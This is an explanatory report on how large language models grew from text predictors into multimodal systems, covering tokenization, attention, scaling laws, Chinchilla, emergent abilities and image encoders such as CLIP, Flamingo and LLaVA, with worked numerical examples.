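# How Large Language Models Became General Multimodal AI, and How Well It Was Foreseen

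## What language models and multimodal models are

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token. A token is the small unit a model processes, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one modality, or kind of data, such as text, images, sound, video or robot movements. Language models became multimodal between 2018 and 2026. GPT-1, which the American company OpenAI released in June 2018, read and wrote only text. On 2 December 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Live, a model for spoken conversation that can also process input from a camera.

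Two examples are enough to explain most of how these models work. One is the sentence "The red kettle is boiling." The other is a photograph of a red kettle, 64 pixels wide and 64 pixels high.

### The sentence

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (such as replacing negative totals with zero) and passes the outcome on. Training sets the parameters automatically. GPT-1 had 117 million of them, and GPT-3, its 2020 successor, had 175 billion.

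A network works on numbers, so the sentence must first be converted into them. A program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries for GPT-3. The tokens might be *The*, *red*, *kett*, *le*, *is*, *boiling* and the full stop, with the rarer word "kettle" split in two. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that training also adjusts.

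What comes out at the other end is a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Given *The red kettle is*, the model might put 20% on *boiling*, 8% on *on*, 3% on *empty*, and so on down to tiny fractions for *parliament*. The text shows which token really came next, so the error is easy to compute: it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. Here that is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Training nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. If the probability of *boiling* rises to 25%, the error falls to about 1.39. The same happens at every position in the text, and together these predictions amount to a probability for the whole:

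P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To write, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

Nobody has to label anything for this scheme, because the next word of the text is itself the right answer. Developers could therefore train on enormous amounts of text. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on 15.6 trillion. The guesses improve steadily as model size, data and training compute (the total arithmetic used to train a model) increase, and fitted formulas called scaling laws predict a model's error from these three quantities.

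Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published in 2017. Its central operation is attention, which lets each position in the text draw information from other positions. Suppose the network has to predict what follows *The red kettle is*. It computes a query from the vector for the last token, *is*, and a key and a value from the vector for every token so far, including *is*. It multiplies the query with each key to get a matching score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%, and mixes the values in those proportions. (Each weight is e raised to the score, divided by the sum of all such terms.) With invented scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1 for *The*, *red*, *kett*, *le* and *is*, the weights are about 3%, 8%, 22%, 59% and 8%. Most of the mix therefore comes from the two tokens of *kettle*, the word a person would also use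 to guess what comes next.

A small network then processes each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vectors it started with, so the vectors change gradually from layer to layer. GPT-1 had 12 of these layers and GPT-3 had 96. The model also receives information about word order, because without it "the kettle is on the stove" and "the stove is on the kettle" would look much alike.

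Predicting text on this scale is called pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it doesn't necessarily answer questions. Given "What is boiling?", it may well continue with more quiz questions, because the web has many lists of questions. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and it makes the model more likely to answer "The kettle". GPT-1 needed separate fine-tuning for each task, while GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology famous in late 2022, ran on a fine-tuned variant of GPT-3.

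### The picture

A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has three brightness values per pixel (for red, green and blue), or 12,288 numbers. Cutting it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives 16 patches of 768 numbers each. An encoder is a network that turns an image or a sound into vectors another network can use. Here it would turn the 16 patches into 16 vectors of the same length as the vectors for words.

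The transformer needs little change to process these vectors. If a user sends the photograph with the question "What colour is the kettle?", the model receives one sequence containing 16 vectors from the picture and perhaps seven or eight from the text. Attention runs across all of them, so the query from *colour* can match the keys of the patches that show the kettle's side. The model can take in sound in the same way, as short slices of time, and video as a series of pictures. Developers have joined encoders and language models in several ways, and some now leave the encoder out. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes that small open Google model as "encoder-free".

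A model that can take in images cannot necessarily produce them. The network in this example still outputs a probability for each entry in its vocabulary, and those entries are pieces of text. To make it produce images or speech, a developer has to add image or sound tokens to the vocabulary or attach a separate generator. Input and output are therefore worth tracking separately, and they have developed at different speeds.

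### Keeping score

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. For example, a benchmark could be a thousand kitchen photographs, each with one question and one stored answer, and a model's score would be the share it got right. One well-known benchmark is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects. *Gemini* (2023), by Google's Gemini Team, reported that the largest of the first Gemini models was the first model to match human experts on MMLU, scoring about 90%. Later models had similarly high scores, and developers moved on to harder tests.

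A model that reaches expert level on MMLU answers written exam questions as well as people who know each subject. This is little evidence of whether it could run a laboratory or notice an everyday problem, such as a kettle that has boiled dry. Claims that a system is "general" often treat exam performance as evidence of these wider abilities.

### Three meanings of "general"

People who call an AI system general may have in mind that it does many tasks, that it handles many modalities, or that its abilities are as broad as a human being's. A system can do many tasks without having much of the other two. GPT-3 translated, summarised, answered trivia questions and wrote simple code, all from one set of parameters, and it never took in anything except text. It was also nowhere near human breadth: OpenAI's researchers reported that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in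 a fridge. (Later models left questions like that behind.)

A model can likewise take in many modalities and still have a narrow use. Google's Gemini Omni Flash takes in text, images, audio and video, as wide a range of inputs as any general Gemini model. The *Gemini* page of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, advertises the Omni line with the words "Create anything from anything". But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*, the model card (the maker's summary of what a model is and does), gives the output as video with audio and the use as making and editing video. Editing video by conversation involves several tasks, but nobody would choose this model to summarise a contract or fix a program.

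A system with human-level breadth must be able to do many tasks, but it can have fewer modalities than most people. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, took a degree from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote a dozen books, and nobody would say that she lacked general intelligence. A machine that worked only through text might in principle match the breadth of human thought, though it could not hear a rattle in an engine or carry a kettle across a room. Formal definitions of general AI disagree about whether such limits count against a machine, because some cover all human work and others cover only the thinking.

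A forecaster who expected "general AI" by some date may be right in one sense of the term and wrong in another, and the evidence for each sense is different. The evidence is fairly simple to lay out for modalities, at least.

### What the systems take in and put out

| System | Date | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | Text | Text |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Text | Text |
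| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Text, images | Text |
| Gemini 1.0 (Google) | December 2023 | Text, images, audio, video | Text; also images in Google's own tests |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | Text, images, audio, video | Text |
| Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | May 2026 | Text, images, audio, video | Video with audio |
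| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | August 2026 | Text, images, audio, video | Text |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Text, images | Text |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | Text, images | Text |
| Gemini 4 Live (Google) | December 2026 | Text, images, audio, video | Text, audio |

The dates given are for first announcement or release, and people sometimes could not use a capability until later. For example, OpenAI said in May 2024 that GPT-4o could produce images, but made that ability available to users only in March 2025. A forecast about what AI "can do" by a given month may be right or wrong depending on which date is used.

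The lower half of the table shows that new models don't always add a modality. GPT-6 Astra handles fewer kinds of data than GPT-4o did two years earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists images as "Input only" and audio and video as unsupported. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, began offering the model on 8 September 2026, and its own *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same support. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists every current Claude model as taking text and images and returning text. Google's general models accept more kinds of input, but Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) both list text as the only output.

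The strongest models became more general mainly by doing more tasks, and after 2024 their makers used separate models for much of the image and speech generation. For example, Google Cloud's catalogue for business customers, *Google models*, describes Gemini 4 Argon as Google's frontier model for difficult work in fields such as coding, finance and science. Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced that model on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The catalogue has separate entries for Nano Banana for images, Omni and Veo for video, Lyria for music, and other Gemini versions for live conversation and speech. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index also has a group for robots. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) presented Gemini 4 Live, one of the conversational models, as a faster and more natural audio model. The software directory TrustList gives its inputs and outputs,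 taken from Google's model card, in the entry *Gemini 4 Live*. A single app may use several of these models, and its users may take them for one.

A model that outputs only text can also take actions. It can write a command that another program carries out, such as a web search, a mouse click or a piece of code, and then read the result as new input. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Astra for "computer use" among other things, and Anthropic lists tool use for all its current models. Software that runs in such a loop, taking a series of actions toward a goal, is called an agent. An agent acts on the world through the tools that developers connect to it, and a table of modalities doesn't list those tools.

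Given the words "The red kettle is", GPT-1 would only have predicted the next word. Eight years later, a model can interpret a photograph of the kettle, discuss it aloud, or write the program that switches the kettle off. This report covers how training on text prediction led to these abilities and what had to be added along the way. It also examines whether the people who tried to forecast AI, many of whom recorded dates and probabilities, foresaw how fast these abilities would come and in what order.

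## How scaling text prediction produced broad ability

OpenAI had to fine-tune GPT-1 separately for each task. GPT-2, which followed in February 2019, could attempt translation, summarisation and question answering without fine-tuning, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token in text from web pages. Those pages included examples of such tasks, which partly explains this ability.

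### Why prediction teaches tasks

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists sentences from GPT-2's training text that happen to include a translation. In one, a man called Burr says he hates the word "perfume" and finds it better in French, and the next word is *parfum*.

Suppose a model is predicting the word *parfum* on a web page that gives an English phrase and its French translation. If nothing in the model's parameters connects English words with French ones, it can only guess from what usually follows "in French", and it might give *parfum* a probability of 0.1%. The error is then −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. If the parameters do encode the connection, *parfum* might get 60%, and the error is about 0.5. Training therefore moves the parameters toward encoding the connection. One page has almost no effect, but the web has many pages that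 give a phrase in two languages. A general mapping between the languages lowers the error on all of them, even for pairs of words the model hasn't been trained on.

Models learn to answer questions in much the same way. Quizzes, exam papers and help pages put answers after questions, and a model predicts the answer better if its parameters hold the fact. In arithmetic, a large model could memorise the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. A procedure for adding digits and carrying takes much less space to store than the longer list, and it also works for sums missing from the training text. Whether training finds such a procedure depends on the model and the data.

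Radford and colleagues also made the argument more formally. A system that does many tasks must estimate P(output | input, task), and language can express the task, input and output as one sequence, such as an instruction to translate, followed by an English sentence and its French translation. Ordinary training on labelled translations would count prediction error only on the French sentence, while pretraining counts it on every token. A model with the lowest possible error on every token also has the lowest possible error on the French ones, so in principle the labels are unnecessary.

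The argument's weak point is that no real training run reaches the lowest possible prediction error. Radford and colleagues reported that, in preliminary experiments, models learned tasks much more slowly by predicting text than from labelled examples. Models are also trained to predict what people write, which isn't always true. The argument showed that prediction could teach tasks, but not how large a model or how much text this would require.

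### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. It chose pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, if other users had approved of the links. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, accuracy rose with model size, from 46% to 55%, 60% and 63%. On CoQA, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a document, the largest model scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four baseline systems without using the test's more than 127,000 training examples.

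Other results were poor. GPT-2 correctly answered only 4% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that scores on tasks such as translation and summarisation were far below the best of the time, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The translation result is still remarkable, because OpenAI had tried to filter out pages in other languages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained for the model to learn from.

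The largest GPT-2 could still have fitted its training text more closely, which was a reason to train larger models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, each on 300 billion tokens, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3). They tested the models on in-context learning, the ability to do a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without further training. For example, a prompt might pair *kettle* with *bouilloire* and *spoon* with *cuillère*, then end with *fork* for the model to translate. The examples affect the numbers the network computes while processing that prompt, but they don't change its parameters.

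Pretraining also rewards learning a task from examples in the text. Many documents, such as vocabulary lists and pages of worked sums, repeat one small task, and a model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will predict the later lines better.

GPT-3's scores, in per cent, show how much the examples could matter:

| Test | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
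| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

"Many" examples usually meant 10 to 100, as many as fit in a 2,048-token prompt. The 71.2% score on TriviaQA was higher than that of any other system Brown and colleagues knew of that answered without looking anything up, including systems fine-tuned for the test.

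Examples in the prompt helped large models more than small ones. In the LAMBADA test, the missing word always ends the sentence, but without examples to show this, a language model also gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues added fill-in-the-blank examples to the prompt, which lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. Across 42 benchmarks combined, scores with only an instruction improved steadily with model size, and scores with many examples improved faster.

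Brown and colleagues did not settle whether GPT-3 learns something new from the prompt or recognises a task from its training. They also found that a bug had let some test questions into the training data. By their analysis, this made little difference on most tests, and they marked or withheld the results where it might have. Later models passed GPT-3's scores long ago, but people still use in-context learning whenever they type an instruction or paste in an example for the model to imitate.

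### The scaling laws

OpenAI had grounds to expect that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would be worth the money. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had reported how the prediction error depends on size. They trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that the error L follows a power law. With N for the number of parameters and plenty of data,

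L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the error by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar formulas hold for the amount of data and for training compute. The shape of the network mattered much less. A model with 6 very wide layers had an error within 3% of a 48-layer model's.

A 5% improvement per doubling is small, but the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the formulas were influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so researchers can use cheap runs with small models to predict the result of an expensive one. GPT-3 tested this by extending the trend for compute by two more orders of magnitude, and the error departed only slightly from the curve.

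Compute itself is easy to estimate. To process one token, a network does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

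With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues favored larger models, estimating that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Other laboratories did much the same, and for two years developers trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

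Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The results differed partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues had trained their models. The adjustments to a model's parameters normally shrink over a training run according to a schedule, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. A model measured partway through such a run performs worse than one given a shorter run with its own schedule, so their method underestimated the value of training on moderate amounts of data. They had also worked mostly with much smaller models and did not count the vocabulary parameters.

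Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the error of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can foresee every word a writer will choose. The A term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the B term is that added by limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Those numbers were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow; margins that small would have required some 600,000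 training runs. The mistake did not affect the main advice. The faulty formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used the figure of about 20 that their two other methods gave. The corrected formula also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the advice against changes in the method and found that it held.

### GPT-3 against Chinchilla

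Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula can be applied by hand to Chinchilla, Gopher and GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Raising that number to the power 0.3478 gives about 8,134, so the size penalty is 482.01 / 8,134, or about 0.059.

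| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND), FLOP | 3.2 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted error | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
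| Actual MMLU score | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Having too little training text increased GPT-3's prediction error more than twice as much as having too few parameters. Gopher had 105 billion more parameters than GPT-3, but they barely helped because they didn't reduce the larger error from too little text. Chinchilla's errors from the two shortages are nearly equal, which is roughly what happens when compute is split well between parameters and text.

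Chinchilla also used almost twice as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI could have used GPT-3's compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The formula predicts an error of 1.99 for that model, so about half of Chinchilla's advantage over GPT-3 comes from the better split between parameters and tokens, and half from the extra compute.

These differences look trivial. An error of 2.01 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.4% for the right token, and an error of 1.97 to 13.9%. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU, the exam benchmark, and did better on 51 of its 57 subjects. Gopher had about the same compute and drew on the same collection of text, so this is a fairly clean test. The gap between GPT-3 and Gopher is less clean. Their predicted errors are almost equal, but Gopher scored 16 points higher. The formula describes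 DeepMind's text and DeepMind's way of splitting it into tokens, and it has no term for the quality of the data, so it can't explain that gap. (All three scores are far below the 90% that Google reported for Gemini at the end of 2023.)

Developers have since gone well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a company also pays each time someone uses the model, and small models are cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds that cost to the calculation. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens with it. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data would reduce the total compute by 28%. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much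 Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

### The same curves for images, video and mathematics

These formulas don't refer to language, and researchers at OpenAI soon tried the method on other data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on images, video, images paired with text, and mathematical problems. In all four domains, the error fell smoothly as model size and compute increased. It followed a power law plus a constant, the same general form as the formula above, where E is the constant.

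They also found that larger image models, once fine-tuned, kept getting better at classifying photographs, even at sizes where the error at predicting images had nearly levelled off. The small remaining reductions in error were apparently still useful. In 2020 their results were good evidence that prediction could be scaled up for more than text, but not that one model could learn everything at once. Scaling laws for native multimodal models, which are trained on several kinds of data together, came only later.

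### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The error falls smoothly, but scores on particular tasks often don't rise smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve for small models. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, and sums with four or five digits needed the full 175 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance.

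Their most instructive case is Word in Context, a test in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both scored at chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues had suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's design, which processes text in one direction only. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it scored above chance.

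*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all five are right. If the digits are treated as independent, which is only approximately true, the score is p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, the score goes from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%, while the average number of correct digits goes from 2.5 to 3.5, 4.5 and 4.9. The model improves steadily, but all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look sudden. A short test can also hide early progress, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a hundred questions.

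Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model they tested scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from which many of the claimed cases came, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

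This settles the arithmetic cases, but not every case.

Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, but had noted that some of the jumps occur in multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pretraining error instead of their size, and scores two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, by the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Even on this continuous measure, performance stayed flat until the pretraining error fell below a threshold, then rose. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes inside small models during training, even with continuous measures.

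The scoring rule explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. The explanation may not matter much to people who use the models, because many useful tasks are all-or-nothing, and steady improvement on them will still seem sudden to users. For example, an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run.

### What can be forecast

Developers can forecast the next model's prediction error quite well from its planned size, data and compute, but predicting its abilities from that error is much harder. Someone who knew in 2020 that the error would fall from 2.01 to 1.97 could not have derived an exam score from it.

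The dispute over sudden abilities suggests that forecasters could predict some of them by measuring small models more finely. If they can estimate how often small models get a single digit right, and how that changes with size, they should not be surprised when larger models start getting whole sums right. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites later work that relates pretraining error to performance on tasks, so there is some hope of predicting one from the other. But this approach works only if the forecaster has thought of the task beforehand and, where there is a real threshold, if some model has already crossed it.

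New techniques also make it harder to forecast abilities from compute trends. Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. It beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. The technique required no retraining, so the models' prediction error was the same before and after its discovery, and a forecast based on compute alone would have missed the gain.

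### Returns to larger pretraining, and the turn to reward

*Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) stresses that diminishing returns are part of the scaling laws. With the corrected formula and a good split between model size and data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the removable error. Chinchilla's removable error was 0.157. Ten times the compute would reduce it to about 0.104, and a hundred times to about 0.069, so the second tenfold increase takes ten times as much compute as the first and removes less error. Larger models also need more data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, which is about fourteen times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

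It is less clear how much this hurts in practice. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, estimated that ten times more compute now adds only 1 to 2 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But the best models of 2025 already scored in the eighties on that test, which leaves little room for even a much better model to score higher, so the small gain reflects the test's ceiling more than the limits of pretraining.

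Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used the results of about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of the six, the limit estimated from older models also fitted newer ones, with an error below 2%, so pretraining compute was still a good guide to the attainable score. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising, so later models could score higher with the same pretraining compute.

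A likely reason is that developers changed what they do after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, the model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks the results. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can easily check the answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer itself, which pretraining treats as one token among hundreds, and the model can find solutions that nobody wrote down. The method still depends on pretraining, since a model that never succeeds produces no attempts to reward.

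OpenAI brought this approach to wide attention with o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method with its R1 model in January 2025. These reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Better training text may also account for some of the progress in mathematics, and the results of Zhang and colleagues don't separate the two causes. Either way, pretraining compute alone was a poor guide to mathematical ability by 2026.

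## How images, sound and video were connected to language models

Researchers could add image input to a text-only model such as GPT-3 or Chinchilla with the least compute by leaving the model almost unchanged and attaching a second network already trained on images. In this design, called late fusion, a separate encoder processes each non-text modality before the language model receives it. A connecting component converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

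### CLIP: an encoder that learned from captions

Around 2020, most image networks learned from collections such as ImageNet, whose photographs people had sorted into 1,000 categories. A network trained this way had no output for anything outside those categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a system OpenAI trained instead on 400 million images and their accompanying text, gathered from the internet.

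OpenAI's CLIP team first trained a network to write each image's caption word by word. It learned slowly, because people can describe the same photograph in many ways. The team then trained a network to match each image to the right caption, which is an easier task, and it learned to recognise ImageNet's categories about twelve times as efficiently.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each reduces its input to a single vector. Suppose a training batch has three photographs and their three captions. CLIP computes a score for all nine pairings:

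| | "a red kettle" | "a dog on a beach" | "a blue bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle photo | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog photo | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bicycle photo | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The scores here are invented for illustration. In the model, each score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by a scaling factor that training also adjusts. With a factor of 10, a cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 3.

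The scores become probabilities in the same way as in attention. For the kettle photo, the right caption gets e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰), or 84%, and the error is −ln 0.84, or 0.17. The dog and bicycle photos each give their own caption 67%, an error of 0.41, so the average over the rows is 0.33. CLIP then does the same down the columns, where each caption has to pick out its photo. The probabilities there are 91%, 58% and 67%, and the average error is 0.35. The loss is the mean of the two averages, 0.34, where pure guessing would give ln 3, or 1.10. For N pairs with scores s,

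L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln(e^sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ e^sᵢⱼ) + ln(e^sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼᵢ) ]

Training raises the three scores on the diagonal and lowers the other six. Researchers call this objective a contrastive loss. Each real batch had 32,768 pairs, which produced more than a billion scores.

To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "A photo of a kettle", and picks the one with the highest score. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples. This matched ResNet-50, a standard network trained on those examples. Developers have since adopted newer encoders such as SigLIP, which also learn by matching images with text.

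CLIP outputs only a score, though. It can rank existing captions, but it can't write one or answer a question.

### Flamingo: new layers in a frozen model

In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) combined Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model, with an image encoder they had trained using CLIP's loss. They froze both models, leaving their parameters unchanged, and trained only the parts between them.

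One of these parts, the Perceiver Resampler, reduces whatever the encoder produces to 64 vectors. It has 64 learned queries, each of which uses attention to collect information from the whole picture or video clip. The other new parts are cross-attention layers, which sit between Chinchilla's own layers. In ordinary attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence, but here the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the 64 image vectors. A word like *colour* can therefore draw on the part of the picture that shows the kettle.

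Inserting untrained layers into a working network would normally wreck its output. Alayrac and colleagues avoided this with a gate:

new vector = old vector + tanh(α) × cross-attention result

α starts at zero, and tanh(0) is zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like Chinchilla. As training moves α away from zero, the image gradually begins to affect the model's output.

Flamingo's training data included over 2 billion captioned images, 27 million short captioned videos and 43 million web pages with pictures among the text. The web pages mattered most, probably because a page with several pictures resembles a prompt with several examples. Leaving them out cut the overall score of a 3-billion-parameter version from 70.7 to 53.4. Like GPT-3, Flamingo could learn in context. Given a few pictures with questions and answers, it could answer a question about a new picture. On VQAv2, a large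 set of questions about photographs, it scored 56.3% without example pictures, 63.1% with four and 67.6% with 32. The best fine-tuned system scored 80.2% after training on 444,000 examples. With 32 examples, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks.

Freezing the language model also helped. When training was allowed to change it, the small version's score fell from 70.7 to 62.7, which Alayrac and colleagues attributed to the model losing what it had learned from text. Training the language model from random weights gave 57.8. Four years later, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents Flamingo as the standard example of a frozen language model with visual adapters.

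### LLaVA: one matrix and some homework

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, showed how little of this machinery was necessary. Their model, LLaVA, joins CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an openly available chat model, with a single matrix W:

H = W × Z

Z holds the encoder's vectors, one for each patch of the image, and H holds vectors of the same length as Vicuna's word vectors. The program puts the vectors in H into the sequence with the user's question, and Vicuna processes the whole sequence with its ordinary attention.

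Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they froze both networks and trained only W on 595,000 captioned images, until the picture vectors worked as input for Vicuna. In the second, they trained W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images with good answers.

Liu and colleagues generated those examples with a text-only version of GPT-4. They gave it the captions of a photograph and the coordinates of the objects in it, and had it write questions and answers as though it could see the picture. On 90 test questions, LLaVA's score rose from 21.5 without the instruction stage to 85.1 with it, where 100 is the score of text-only GPT-4 working from written descriptions. GPT-4 also graded the answers, which may have raised the score of a model trained on GPT-4's writing.

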